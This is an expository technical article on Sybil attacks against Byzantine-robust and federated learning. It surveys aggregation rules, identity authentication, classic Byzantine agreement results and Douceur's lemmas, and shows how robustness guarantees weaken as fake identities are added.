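# Sybil Attacks and Authenticated Identities in Byzantine-Robust Learning

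## Training with many participants, and what an identity guarantees

Byzantine-robust learning trains one model from the contributions of many participants, some of which may be faulty or hostile. A participant is a machine or an organisation that does a share of the training. Methods in this field usually guarantee a good result as long as hostile participants stay below some share of the total, often a half or less. But a running system can't count participants directly, so it counts identities, which are the names, accounts or cryptographic keys that participants use. In a Sybil attack, one adversary registers many identities, so counting identities no longer measures the share of hostile participants, which the guarantee depends on.

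*Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records* (Tertulino, Almeida and Alencar, 2026) describes the problem for hospitals that train a shared model to predict deaths in hospital. If ten updates reach the server, its operator cannot be sure from the updates alone whether ten hospitals sent them or one adversary with ten accounts did.

### One round of training

A model is a long list of numbers, its parameters, and training adjusts them to reduce a cost that measures the model's errors. The gradient is the direction in which the cost rises fastest, so each training step moves the parameters the opposite way. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, set out the usual arrangement with a central server. At the start of round $t$ the server sends the current parameters $x_t$ to all $n$ participants. Each honest participant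 draws a sample of data, computes an estimate $V_i$ of the gradient from it and sends that back. The server combines the estimates with some function $F$ and takes a step of size $\gamma_t$:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t - \gamma_t \, F(V_1, \dots, V_n)$$

Then the next round begins. In each round, a participant sends an update, which is a gradient in this version and a changed set of model weights in others. Blanchard and colleagues assume that the server is reliable and that it substitutes a vector of zeros for any update that fails to arrive. Robust learning depends almost entirely on the choice of $F$.

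Training can also run without a server. *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning* (Werthenbach and Pouwelse, 2023) studies a version in which each participant trains its own copy of the model, sends it to its neighbours in a network, and combines the copies it receives with its own before the next round. The participants therefore run $F$ in parallel, each on a handful of updates, and none of them sees every update. Each participant's risk then depends on the share of its own neighbours that are hostile. An adversary who can choose where its identities connect may be able to surround particular participants with far fewer than half of the identities in the network.

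Federated learning, which Google introduced in 2017, is distributed training in which the data never leave the participants. Phone keyboards are a well-known use: Li, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Threats and Defenses in Federated Learning Life Cycle*, list Google's Gboard among the deployed systems. Each participant usually trains for a while on its own data and sends back changed weights $w_k$, and the server averages them in proportion to the number of training examples $n_k$ that each participant declares:

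$$w = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{\sum_j n_j} \, w_k$$

The server cannot see the data behind an update, which makes hostile participants harder to deal with in two ways. First, it relies on the dataset sizes that participants declare, and *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh, 2018) points out that an adversary can inflate its weight by cloning its dataset. Second, honest participants hold different kinds of data. Blanchard and colleagues assume that honest updates are independent draws scattered around the same true gradient, which makes an update far from the rest suspicious. Fung and colleagues give an example of ten participants who each hold images of a different handwritten digit. The honest participant with the 1s will send an update unlike the others, and a rule that discards outliers may discard it.

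### The Byzantine participant, and why averaging fails

A Byzantine participant may send anything. The term comes from distributed computing, where it covers crashes and garbled messages as well as sabotage. The proofs in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) consider a worst case in which Byzantine participants know the whole system and learning algorithm and collude with each other. *Fast Machine Learning with Byzantine Workers and Servers* (2019) also gives them unlimited computing power and arbitrarily fast communication. Presumably no real attacker is this strong, but a guarantee against such an attacker also holds against weaker ones and against malfunctions.

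These assumptions already let all hostile participants coordinate fully, so a Sybil attack adds hostile participants but doesn't let any of them do something an ordinary Byzantine participant couldn't.

For the plain average, one is enough. Suppose $F$ is the mean of the $n$ updates and participant $n$ wants the result to be some vector $U$ of its choice. It sends

$$V_n = nU - \sum_{i=1}^{n-1} V_i$$

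and the mean comes out as exactly $U$. With nine honest participants who each send the value 1 and an attacker who wants −5, the attacker sends −59, since (9 − 59)/10 = −5. Blanchard and colleagues prove the same for every weighted sum with fixed non-zero weights, so weighting by declared sample size doesn't help. Giving the attacker a weight of zero would help, but the operator would first have to know who the attacker is.

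An attacker must know the other updates to carry out the exact version of the attack. Without that knowledge, the attacker has less precise control over the mean but can still move it arbitrarily far by sending a large enough vector. Screening for very large updates would not catch every attack, because, as Yin and colleagues caution, a small number of Byzantine machines can significantly reduce performance even with moderate values, which are hard to detect.

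### The median, the trimmed mean and Krum

Robust aggregation replaces the mean with a rule that limits the effect of a hostile minority. Resisting attack is easy if the server doesn't have to learn anything. Yin and colleagues give the example of a server that ignores every message and always outputs zero, so no attacker can influence it. The rules below try to resist attack while still using the honest updates. $V_{i,k}$ denotes the $k$-th number in participant $i$'s update.

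The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value separately for each parameter:

$$[\mathrm{med}]_k = \mathrm{median}\{V_{1,k}, \dots, V_{n,k}\}$$

When fewer than half of the values are hostile, the middle one always lies between values that honest participants sent.

The trimmed mean removes the largest and the smallest fraction $\beta$ of the values for each parameter and averages the set $U_k$ that remains:

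$$[\mathrm{trmean}_\beta]_k = \frac{1}{(1-2\beta)\,n} \sum_{x \in U_k} x$$

If $\beta$ is at least the hostile share, any hostile value that survives the trimming lies within the range of the honest ones.

Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues introduced, selects one whole update instead of working number by number. Let $f$ be the number of Byzantine participants that the operator plans for, and let $N(i)$ be the $n-f-2$ updates nearest to $V_i$. Each update gets a score, and the rule returns the update with the lowest:

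$$s(i) = \sum_{j \in N(i)} \lVert V_i - V_j \rVert^2, \qquad \mathrm{Krum} = V_{i^*}, \quad i^* = \arg\min_i s(i)$$

An update is selected if it lies in a tight cluster with most of the others. The score counts only near neighbours because, if it summed the squared distances to *all* other updates, two colluding participants could get their choice selected. One would send a vector remote enough to shift the mean of all the updates, and the other would submit that shifted mean, which has the smallest total squared distance to the updates.

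Krum's proof requires $n > 2f + 2$. Each neighbour list has $n-f-2$ entries, at most $f$ of which can be hostile, so this condition ensures that every list includes at least one honest update. A hostile update therefore can't get a low score without being near an honest one. With ten participants, the condition allows $f = 3$ at most. The proof also requires the spread of the honest updates to be small compared with the size of the true gradient.

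In an invented case with a single parameter, seven honest participants send 0.8, 0.9, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.1 and 1.2, and three hostile ones each send 100. The mean is 30.7. The median and the trimmed mean with $\beta = 0.3$ are both 1.1. Krum with $f = 3$ scores each value by the sum of its squared distances to its five nearest neighbours. The value 1.0 has the lowest score, 0.08. Each 100 scores about 29,000, because it has only two other copies and its remaining three neighbours must come from honest participants.

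So three hostile updates out of ten do little damage here. But none of these formulas uses information about who controls an identity. Each rule takes $n$ vectors and gives them all the same standing, and the operator has to set $\beta$ or $f$ by guessing how many are hostile.

### What "authenticated identity" can mean

Papers on robust learning often assume that participants have "authenticated" identities. The word covers at least four properties, and a system can have some without the others.

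The most basic guarantee is that the receiver knows which identity sent a message and that nobody altered it on the way. A secret key shared between each participant and the server is enough to provide this. The sender computes a short tag from the message and the key, and the server recomputes the tag to check it. Without this guarantee, an adversary can send poisoned messages in the name of Hospital 4, or of all ten hospitals, without registering any identities. Reputation doesn't solve this, because reports and scores can be attached to the wrong machine. *Universe Detectors for Sybil Defense in Ad Hoc Wireless Networks* (2008) notes that a faulty machine can pose as its neighbours when receivers can't match messages to senders.

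A tag computed with a shared key proves who sent a message only to the two parties who hold the key, since either of them could have computed it. Proving this to a third party requires a digital signature, which the sender makes with a private key and anyone can check with the matching public key. Without signatures, a hostile participant in a network with no server can equivocate by sending one neighbour a good update and another a poisoned one, and neither neighbour can prove to the other what it received. With signatures, two conflicting updates from the same participant for the same round prove the equivocation. Signatures also protect participants against false accusations from the server. The hospital system of Tertulino and colleagues gets a similar effect with a shared ledger, where each hospital records a fingerprint of its update in a signed transaction. The server is supposed to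 use only updates that match a recorded fingerprint, and an auditor can later check which key each update is tied to.

Another property is distinctness, which means that no controller holds more than one identity. Without it, Sybil attacks are possible. The name comes from *Sybil*, Flora Rheta Schreiber's 1973 book about a woman being treated for what psychiatrists then called multiple personality disorder. Brian Zill suggested the name to his Microsoft Research colleague John Douceur, whose 2002 paper made it standard.

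Signatures do not prevent one participant from posing as many. An adversary can generate a thousand key pairs on a laptop and sign a thousand updates, and every signature will be valid. The server can verify that the holder of key 412 signed update 412, but not whether the same person also holds key 413. Bazzi and Konjevod note in *On the Establishment of Distinct Identities in Overlay Networks* that standard authentication prevents the impersonation of existing identities but not the proliferation of new ones. The adversary also doesn't need more hardware for each identity. *Secure Distributed Training at Scale* (2021) observes that an attacker can divide a fixed stock of processors among any number of identities.

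Signatures alone don't show that identities belong to distinct participants, which is easy to miss because they often appear alongside something that does. *Universe Detectors* describes a receiver who discards surplus identities by checking signatures against verified certificates, which works only because somebody verified the certificates earlier. *Basil* (2021), a method for training without a server, assumes that participants can check who sent each message, and infers that a hostile participant can neither pose as someone else nor invent extra identities. Checking the sender does prevent impersonation, but it prevents extra identities only under the further assumption that someone has already vetted the list of accepted keys. Douceur argues in *The Sybil Attack* that without some central authority the attack is always possible except under unrealistic conditions. Where an authority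 does exist, according to Tertulino and colleagues, obtaining a fake identity becomes as hard as deceiving or corrupting whoever issues the credentials.

Bazzi and Konjevod use the speed of messages to test whether a group of identities contains enough separate machines, without needing to know who anybody is. Suppose two machines, A and B, are honest, and a single corrupt machine lies closer to A than half the distance between them. The corrupt machine can delay its replies to look farther away than it is, but it can't look nearer, so none of the identities it invents can prove that they are within that half-distance of B. If $m$ identities prove that they are that close to A and another $m$ prove that they are that close to B, at least $m$ of them are separate machines, though nobody can tell which.

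The last property is persistence, which means that an identity in round 50 belongs to the same controller as in round 1. Any defence that judges participants by their record relies on it. Without it, an adversary can misbehave, abandon the identity and return under a new one with a clean history, which security researchers call whitewashing. Douceur notes that a hash of a public key already makes a persistent and unforgeable identity. A key lets an honest participant show that it is the same one as before, but nothing forces a hostile participant to do so. To keep an adversary tied to its bad record, a system has to restrict new identities, which is again the problem of distinctness. Douceur remarked that most earlier research on electronic identity had addressed persistence and unforgeability but not distinctness.

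### Sybil identities, impersonation and compromise

An adversary can also gain influence by taking over honest participants, for instance by breaking into a hospital's computers. A rule such as the median cannot distinguish a compromised hospital from a Sybil identity, but the two affect the count differently. Let $h$ be the number of honest identities and $s$ the number of Sybils. A compromise turns one honest identity hostile without changing the total $n$, so the adversary eventually runs out of targets. A new Sybil raises both $s$ and $n$ without changing $h$, and if creating identities requires no resources, the number of Sybils has no natural limit. Impersonation affects the count in roughly the same way as a compromise, but the real participant still holds its key and can still send its own messages, so the server has something to check the forgery against.

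Message authentication stops impersonation, and vetting new identities can stop Sybils. Neither stops a compromised hospital, which has a valid key and a valid credential. Tertulino and colleagues acknowledge that the identity check in their own system cannot prevent credentialed hospitals from poisoning their own updates, and they recommend adding a robust rule for those cases. Fung and colleagues deliberately treat Sybils and compromised participants together, assuming that an adversary can get past any account verification by either creating accounts or compromising honest ones. That is reasonable for testing a defence that uses only updates, but it would be a poor assumption for judging an identity check because it assumes that the check fails.

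*SoK: The Ghost Trilemma* (2023) considers a borderline case, in which a real participant hands its unique identification token to someone else under pressure or for an outside payment. The recipient now runs several identities, which are Sybils by definition even though each began as a separate, genuine participant. An admission check would have correctly passed them all, because the transfer came afterwards.

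## What proofs about agreement require of identities

Robust learning took its worst-case adversary from distributed computing, where the classic proofs assume that every participant has exactly one known name. In 1982 Lamport, Shostak and Pease, in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, asked how generals camped around an enemy city can settle on a common plan by messenger when some of them are traitors. (Lamport had first thought of Albanian generals. In a note on *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), he recalls that Jack Goldberg advised him to find another name, because there were Albanians outside Albania, and that he then thought of Byzantine generals himself.)

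All loyal generals must adopt the same plan, and a few traitors must not be able to make it a bad one. The proposed approach is that every general reports an observation to all the others, and then each general applies the same rule, such as a majority vote, to the whole set of reports. This works only if the loyal generals all hold the same reports. So the problem comes down to how one general, the commander, can send a value to the rest, the lieutenants, under two conditions:

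- All loyal lieutenants obey the same order.
- If the commander is loyal, every loyal lieutenant obeys the order that the commander sent.

### Three generals, without signatures and with them

Lamport and colleagues start with "oral" messages. Every message arrives unaltered, and the receiver knows who sent it and can tell when an expected message is missing. These messages are authenticated but unsigned, so a lieutenant can't prove to anyone else what the commander ordered.

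With oral messages, coping with $m$ traitors takes at least $3m+1$ generals. The smallest impossible case has three generals and one traitor. Suppose the commander orders Lieutenant 1 to attack, and Lieutenant 2 reports that the commander told him to retreat. Either Lieutenant 2 is lying or the commander sent two different orders, and Lieutenant 1 has no way to tell which. If the commander is loyal, Lieutenant 1 has to attack. Since both situations look the same to him, he has to attack in both. By the same reasoning, if the commander tells Lieutenant 2 to retreat, Lieutenant 2 has to retreat whatever Lieutenant 1 reports. A traitorous commander can therefore split them by sending each a different order. (Lamport and colleagues warn readers to be suspicious of informal arguments like this one, and refer them to an earlier paper for the rigorous proof.)

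A fourth general solves the problem. Each lieutenant passes on the commander's order, then takes the majority of the three versions he has. If the commander is loyal and one lieutenant lies, each loyal lieutenant has two true copies and one false one. If the commander is the traitor and sends three different orders, the lieutenants exchange them honestly, so they all have the same three orders and reach the same result.

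The bound for larger groups follows by simulation. Suppose some method let $3m$ generals cope with $m$ traitors. Three generals could then use it by each playing the parts of $m$ generals, and a single traitor among the three would control only $m$ parts. That would solve the three-general case, which is impossible. A general who plays $m$ parts acts like a Sybil attacker, but this happens only in the proof, since each general has one part in the problem itself.

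Signatures remove the $3m+1$ bound. Lamport and colleagues now assume that nobody can forge a loyal general's signature or alter a signed message without detection, and that anyone can verify a signature. Traitors may still sign for each other. The commander signs the order, and each lieutenant countersigns it and passes it on. If a traitorous commander signs "attack" for one lieutenant and "retreat" for the other, each lieutenant receives both orders and knows that only the commander could have signed them. The lieutenants then reach the same decision by applying a rule fixed in advance, such as "retreat if the orders conflict". If the commander is loyal, a traitorous lieutenant can't produce a second order with the commander's signature.

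For $m$ traitors, the method takes $m+1$ rounds of messages and works with any number of generals. An order that first reaches a loyal lieutenant in the last round carries the countersignatures of $m$ lieutenants. If the commander is a traitor, at most $m-1$ of those lieutenants can be traitors, so at least one of them is loyal and has already sent the order to everyone.

Signatures ensure that loyal generals work from the same set of reports, but traitors can still influence the plan. If most of the reports come from traitors, the traitors win a majority vote.

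### Both methods start from a list

"The Byzantine Generals Problem" assumes that the generals know in advance who the other generals are. With oral messages, four generals can reach agreement despite one traitor. If that traitor also enrols under a second name, two of the five names belong to a traitor, and tolerating two traitors would require seven generals.

The signed method also needs the list. Suppose there are four names, the generals use the two-round version, which tolerates one traitor, and a single traitor is both the commander and Lieutenant 3. As commander, the traitor signs "attack" for Lieutenants 1 and 2. In the last round, as Lieutenant 3, the traitor countersigns a "retreat" order and gives it only to Lieutenant 1. Lieutenant 1 has conflicting orders and retreats, while Lieutenant 2 has seen only "attack" and attacks. Every signature is valid, but two of the names are traitorous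 and the two-round version tolerates only one. The generals could run enough rounds to tolerate all but two of the names being traitorous, but they would need to know how many names there are. If a traitor can keep adding names, no fixed number of rounds is enough.

The generals also need to know which signature belongs to whom. *Permissionless Consensus* (Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden, 2023), an analysis of blockchain protocols, cites a result by Borcherding about a fixed set of participants who can sign messages but don't know each other's public keys at the start. If a third or more of them may be Byzantine, agreement is impossible even when messages arrive on time. So without a shared list of keys, signatures don't let participants tolerate more Byzantine members than they could with oral messages.

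### Douceur's lemmas on building a list

Douceur asked in 2002 whether participants who start out as strangers could build such a list themselves. In his model, a broadcast channel connects entities that are either correct or faulty. Any message from a correct entity reaches every other correct entity within a bounded time. Each correct entity presents one identity, and a faulty entity presents as many as it can get others to accept. Douceur leaves out direct wires between entities because a wire would be centrally supplied evidence of a distinct entity at the other end. The model's other assumptions favor the defenders, which makes his negative results stronger.

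Without a trusted authority, an entity can judge an identity by testing it directly or by relying on identities that it has already accepted. A direct test sets a task that one entity couldn't do for two identities at once. Douceur describes a test for each of three resources. An entity can accept only replies that arrive within a short time, which tests communication. It can make each identity store a large amount of incompressible data and later ask for excerpts, which tests storage. Or it can set a puzzle, which tests computation. The challenger sends a random value $y$, and the identity has to find $x$ and $z$ such that the hash of the three joined together ends in $b$ zero bits:

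$$\mathrm{LSB}_b\big(\mathrm{hash}(x \,|\, y \,|\, z)\big) = 0$$

With a good hash function, the only way to find an input whose hash starts with the required number of zero bits is trial and error. Each additional zero bit doubles the expected work, while checking an answer takes a single hash.

A test can't require more resources than the weakest legitimate entity has. Let $\rho$ be the ratio of a faulty entity's resources to the weakest legitimate entity's. By Lemma 1, the faulty entity can present $\lfloor\rho\rfloor$ identities ($\rho$ rounded down). If the test has to admit a laptop that computes one million hashes a second, an attacker who computes 50 million a second can pass it 50 times.

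By Lemma 2, the tests must be simultaneous. If an entity tests identities at different times, a single faulty entity can get any number of them accepted, because it can pass one test and then use the same resources for the next. If a puzzle takes the attacker one minute, it can gain 1,440 identities a day. Storage tests partly avoid this problem, since the challenger can keep asking for new excerpts and drop any identity that fails. But honest participants then have to keep most of their storage full of test data for as long as they take part. Douceur suggests that this could be useful data, encrypted with a different key for each identity.

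Suppose an entity lets accepted identities vouch for others, and accepts any identity that $q$ of them vouch for. By Lemma 3, a set $F$ of faulty entities can then present an unlimited number of identities if it has at least $q$ members, or if its combined resources equal those of $q + |F|$ minimally capable entities. A set with fewer than $q$ members uses its resources to pass $q$ direct tests, and the identities it gains this way vouch for all the rest. The additional $|F|$ covers resources lost to rounding on each machine. For example, let $q = 5$ and let two attackers each have 3.5 times the resources of the weakest entity, for a total of $7 = 5 + 2$. Each passes three tests, which gives them six identities, and any five of those can vouch for any number of new ones.

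Vouching also fails, to a lesser extent, if the correct entities run their tests at different times. An attacker with minimal resources can divide the set $C$ of correct entities into groups of at least $q$ and present a different identity to each group. Every identity then has enough vouchers, so by Lemma 4 the attacker gets $g = \lfloor |C|/q \rfloor$ identities. With 100 correct entities and $q = 10$, a machine that should have one identity gets ten. Douceur calculates that if a system tolerates a share $\varphi$ of faulty identities, it tolerates only a share $\varphi/g$ of faulty entities. For a tolerance of one third and $g = 10$, this is one entity in 30. The exact figure is a little better, one in 21, because the fake identities also increase the total. Ten fake identities and 20 honest ones make 30, of which a third are fake.

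To prevent this, all entities must test each other at the same time, so each honest entity has to pass many tests at once. It can combine puzzles by joining every challenger's $y$ into one long string and searching for a single solution, which is why the puzzle allows both a prefix and a suffix. An attacker could try this for several fake identities, but the challenger would notice that they all returned the same string. Storage tests probably can't be combined, because data stored for one challenger takes up space needed for another's.

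### Certification, and what Douceur left open

Douceur's lemmas imply that a system can do without a central authority only if entities have nearly identical resources, they all test all identities at the same time, and the number of vouchers required exceeds the number of failures in the whole system. He claims that no large distributed system can meet these conditions, and concludes that identities can be kept distinct only if a central authority certifies them.

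Douceur counts as authorities both companies that issue certificates, such as VeriSign, and organizations that a system relies on implicitly. The storage system CFS derived identities partly from internet addresses, so it relied on ICANN, the body that oversees their allocation. He warns that designers who rely on an implicit authority can lose it without noticing. For example, a proposed privacy feature for IPv6, the newer internet protocol, would have removed much of the central allocation that CFS assumed.

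Certification became the classical answer to Sybil attacks, but Douceur doesn't explain how an authority would ensure that each entity gets only one identity. An authority that ties certificates to internet addresses or to keys built into devices can confirm that someone holds the address or the device, but someone with fifty devices could still get fifty certificates. Bazzi and Konjevod point out that a central authority needs some form of direct knowledge of the entities. Douceur's model has no such authority, so he didn't need to work out what it would have to know or how it would find out.

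Douceur judges the three conditions unrealistic for large networks of strangers, but he doesn't prove this. A dozen laboratories with similar hardware could perhaps meet them, although they could probably also exchange keys in person. His conclusion also depends on his model, in which the broadcast channel leaves out where machines are. Bazzi and Konjevod assumed that machines have locations, which allowed them to devise their distance test.

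Lemmas 2 and 3 allow an attacker unlimited identities, but Lemmas 1 and 4 allow only a finite number, and Douceur grants that the increase in Lemma 4 may be acceptable in some systems. Protocols that require computing power or money in exchange for influence depend on keeping the number of identities finite.

### Forged names and shared names

Later theorems relax the assumptions about identity one at a time. Okun (2010), in *On the Power of Impersonation Attacks*, keeps a fixed and known list of $n$ participants but no longer assumes that a receiver knows who sent each message. All participants are honest and their messages arrive on time, but in every round an outside adversary can send each participant up to $k$ additional messages under false names.

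Even with $k = 1$, no deterministic algorithm solves consensus, in which all participants must decide on one common value. Suppose the outcome depends on whether participant 7 starts with 0 or 1. The adversary sends everyone a second set of messages in 7's name, as if 7 had started with the other value. The others would see the same messages if the real and forged versions of 7 were swapped, so their decision can't depend on which starting value is real. Okun extends this argument round by round to show that the adversary can keep the participants undecided forever.

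Consensus is much easier if participants can make random choices. They can then reach it with probability 1 as long as $n > 2k$. To do this, each receiver discards both messages whenever two arrive under the same name. It then loses at most $k$ genuine messages per round, which algorithms that tolerate $k$ crashed participants can handle.

*Byzantine agreement with homonyms* (Delporte-Gallet, Fauconnier and colleagues, 2013) studies roughly the reverse of a Sybil attack, in which several participants share one identifier. There are $N$ participants, of whom up to $f$ are Byzantine, and $\ell$ different identifiers. A Byzantine participant can't change its identifier, and the algorithms are deterministic. Agreement always requires $N > 3f$. The table gives the further condition on $\ell$, which is necessary and sufficient. The right-hand column covers the case where any finite number of messages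 may get lost.

| Power of a Byzantine participant | All messages arrive on time | Some messages may get lost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Can send a recipient several messages per round | $\ell > 3f$ | $\ell > \frac{N+3f}{2}$ |
| Can send a recipient only one message per round, and recipients can count identical messages | $\ell > f$ | $\ell > f$ |

In their proof for the condition $\ell > 3f$, Delporte-Gallet and colleagues have each group of participants with the same identifier act as one participant. The members of an entirely honest group can agree on their next step, so the group behaves like one honest participant. A group with a Byzantine member may behave like a Byzantine participant, but there are at most $f$ such groups. A second Byzantine member in the same group adds nothing, because one Byzantine participant can already send every message that the two could send.

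This suggests a way to limit the influence of Sybil identities. Delporte-Gallet and colleagues mention internet domain names as possible identifiers. If a system verified which domain each message came from and counted domains instead of accounts, an adversary with a thousand accounts in one domain would control one group. But the system would still have to limit how many domains the adversary could use.

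When messages may get lost, adding honest participants can make agreement impossible. With one Byzantine participant and four identifiers, four participants can agree but five can't, because the number of identifiers $\ell$ would have to exceed $(5+3)/2 = 4$. Two honest participants with the same identifier but different inputs can look like one Byzantine participant that contradicts itself.

Identifiers matter here because participants may lie. According to *The consensus problem in Homonymous models*, a thesis on the same model, participants in a synchronous system can reach consensus even without identifiers if they can fail only by crashing or omitting messages.

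### Unknown membership

Participants can reach agreement without knowing how many of them there are. Khanchandani and Wattenhofer (2021), in *Byzantine Agreement with Unknown Participants and Failures*, assume that each participant has exactly one identity, which it can't forge when it sends a message directly, and that messages arrive in regular rounds. Nobody knows the total $n$ or the number $f$ of Byzantine participants. Agreement is still possible whenever $n > 3f$, the same bound as before. It is impossible if messages don't arrive in regular rounds, even if termination need only be probabilistic.

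In their algorithms, each participant counts the identities it has heard from so far and applies thresholds such as one third to that count. Suppose there are seven honest participants and three Byzantine ones, and only one Byzantine participant has contacted participant A. A has heard from eight identities (counting itself), so a one-third threshold requires at least three messages, at least two of which must come from honest participants. The two silent Byzantine participants lowered A's threshold but also gave up their votes.

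These algorithms stop working if one participant can have many identities. Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden prove that when participants can create unlimited identities without needing a scarce resource, no protocol solves Byzantine agreement for any Byzantine share above zero. This holds for any finite set of participants, even if everyone knows who the participants are, all of them are always active and all messages arrive on time. The participants don't know which identities belong to whom.

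The proof compares three situations. For a Byzantine share of up to 1%, it uses 201 participants, each with an input of 0 or 1. If all the inputs are the same, the honest participants must decide on that value.

1. There are 200 honest participants and one Byzantine participant, and everyone's input is 0. The Byzantine participant creates 200 identities that act like honest participants with input 1. The honest participants must decide 0.
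2. One honest participant, Alice, has input 0, and the other 199 honest participants have input 1. The Byzantine participant creates 199 identities with input 0 and one with input 1. Alice sees 200 identities with each input, exactly as in situation 1, so she decides 0. Since honest participants must agree, the others decide 0 as well.
3. Everyone's input is 1, but Alice is now Byzantine too and acts as if hers were 0. The 199 honest participants see exactly what they saw in situation 2, so they decide 0. But they were supposed to decide 1.

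Only two of the 201 participants in situation 3 are Byzantine, just under 1%, and the same result holds for any smaller share if the group is large enough. Signatures don't help, because the adversary has the private keys for all the identities it created.

Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden conclude that a protocol has to limit the adversary by something scarce and costly, such as computing power or money. Agreement is then possible again under conditions that include the familiar bounds of a half and a third, now applied to shares of that resource. If protocols have no information about who is currently taking part, a randomised protocol can reach agreement with high probability when messages arrive on time and Byzantine participants hold less than half of the resource. No deterministic protocol can guarantee agreement in this setting, even if Byzantine participants hold an arbitrarily small non-zero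 share and do nothing worse than crash or delay messages. If influence instead depends on locked-up currency, every honest owner of that currency is active and signatures are available, a deterministic protocol can guarantee agreement as long as Byzantine participants hold less than a third of the currency. This holds even if messages are delayed unpredictably for some unknown period.

### What carries over to training

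When a reliable server coordinates training, it sends every participant the same parameters, so the participants don't have to agree among themselves as the generals do, and the $3m+1$ bound doesn't apply. The server still has to combine their reports in a way that a few traitors can't exploit, and the limits of robust aggregation, such as Krum's $n > 2f+2$, come from that step. Those limits are also stated in numbers of identities, so they require a reliable list of participants, as the generals' methods do.

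Okun's impossibility result matters less for training. His adversary can prevent participants from ever agreeing on exactly one value, but a server that receives two updates from Hospital 4 can discard both and continue training. With $k$ forgeries per round, the server loses at most $k$ honest updates. This assumes that the real hospital also sends an update in that round. If the hospital is offline, the server receives only the forgery and counts it.

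The argument about unlimited identities carries over more directly. Suppose half of the identities send updates that fit one population of patients, and the other half send updates that fit a very different one. If an adversary could have created either half by simulating honest hospitals, a server that sees only the updates can't tell which half is real. Accepting an approximate answer doesn't help much, because the two averages can be far apart. But a server in training may also have trusted data of its own, which it can use to test whether an update improves the model, whereas the participants in Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden's proof have no independent way to check anyone's input.

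Without a server, participants only need to keep their models close together, but Lamport and colleagues show that approximate agreement requires as many loyal generals as exact agreement. Suppose three generals, one of them a traitor, had a method for agreeing on a time of attack to within ten minutes. The commander could then send 1:00 to mean "attack" and 2:00 to mean "retreat". A lieutenant who ends up with 1:10 or earlier attacks, and one who ends up with 1:50 or later retreats. Anyone in between asks the other lieutenant and copies his decision, or retreats if he is undecided too. Two loyal lieutenants' times are never more than ten minutes apart, so one can't decide to attack while the other decides to retreat. The generals would therefore have solved the exact problem, which is impossible for three generals when one is a traitor.

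Khanchandani and Wattenhofer's version of approximate agreement is closer to training. Each participant starts with a number, and every honest participant must finish with a number inside the range of the honest starting values. This also requires $n > 3f$. A model update contains many numbers, though, and keeping each one inside its honest range does not guarantee that the result is a weighted average of the honest updates. If the honest updates are $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$, the vector $(1,0)$ is within the honest range in both coordinates but is not a weighted average of the two.

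## How the guarantees of robust training change as fake identities are added

Proofs about robust training require the share of Byzantine identities to stay below a limit, and they bound the error those identities can cause when it does. Both the limit and the error bound are stated in terms of the number of Byzantine identities $f$ and the total number of identities $n$. If a single adversary runs all the Byzantine identities, with $s$ Sybils and $h$ honest identities, then $f = s$ and $n = h + s$. Substituting these values shows how much each added Sybil weakens the guarantees.

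### The error bound, counted in Sybils

Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, rate an aggregation rule $F$ by a number $\kappa$, its robustness coefficient. Let $S$ be any group of $n-f$ identities and $\bar V_S$ the average of their updates. The rule's output must satisfy

$$\lVert F(V_1,\dots,V_n) - \bar V_S \rVert^2 \;\le\; \kappa \cdot \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i \in S} \lVert V_i - \bar V_S \rVert^2$$

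So the squared error is at most $\kappa$ times the variance within the group. This bound has to hold for every group of that size, because the server doesn't know which group is honest.

Let $G^2$ be an upper limit on the variance of the honest gradients, which differ because participants hold different data. After $T$ rounds, training with the rule $F$ produces a model $\hat\theta$ for which

$$\lVert \nabla \mathcal{L}_H(\hat\theta) \rVert^2 \;\le\; 4\kappa G^2 + \frac{4L\,(\mathcal{L}_H(\theta_0) - \mathcal{L}^*)}{T}$$

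Here $\mathcal{L}_H$ is the average loss of the honest participants, $\mathcal{L}^*$ is its lowest value, $\theta_0$ is the initial model and $L$ limits how quickly gradients can change. The left side would be zero at a point where honest training stops. Only the second term on the right shrinks as training continues.

No rule can have a $\kappa$ below $f/(n-2f)$, which becomes $s/(h-s)$ after substituting $n=h+s$ and $f=s$. To see why, suppose 100 identities send 0 and ten send 1. If the ten are Sybils, the honest updates have zero variance, so the rule has to output 0. But the ten could instead be honest, with ten Sybils among the identities that sent 0. The honest updates would then be 90 zeros and ten ones, with an average of 0.1 and a variance of 0.09. The rule receives the same inputs and still outputs 0, so its squared error is 0.01, which is 10/90 of the variance.

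That argument covers a single use of a rule. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, prove a similar limit for any training algorithm. On some problems, the squared gradient of the final model must be at least

$$\frac{1}{4}\cdot\frac{f}{n-2f}\,G^2 \;=\; \frac{1}{4}\cdot\frac{s}{h-s}\,G^2$$

They also prove an upper bound of $\kappa G^2$ on the squared gradient averaged over many rounds. If a rule had the smallest possible $\kappa$, the two bounds would differ only by a factor of four. They know of no rule with exactly this $\kappa$, though some come within a constant factor.

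The table gives $\kappa$ for 100 honest identities. The columns for the three rules leave out a constant, which is 6 for the trimmed mean and Krum and 4 for the median.

| Sybils $s$ | Share of all identities | Smallest possible: $\frac{s}{h-s}$ | Trimmed mean: $\frac{sh}{(h-s)^2}$ | Median: $\frac{h^2}{(h-s)^2}$ | Krum: $\frac{h}{h-s}$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.0% | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.02 | 1.01 |
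| 10 | 9.1% | 0.11 | 0.12 | 1.23 | 1.11 |
| 50 | 33.3% | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 90 | 47.4% | 9 | 90 | 100 | 10 |
| 99 | 49.7% | 99 | 9,900 | 10,000 | 100 |

The first Sybil adds 0.01 to the value in the third column, the fiftieth adds 0.04, the ninetieth adds 0.9, and the ninety-ninth adds 50. An adversary with 90 Sybils therefore gains far more from nine more than it did from its first nine.

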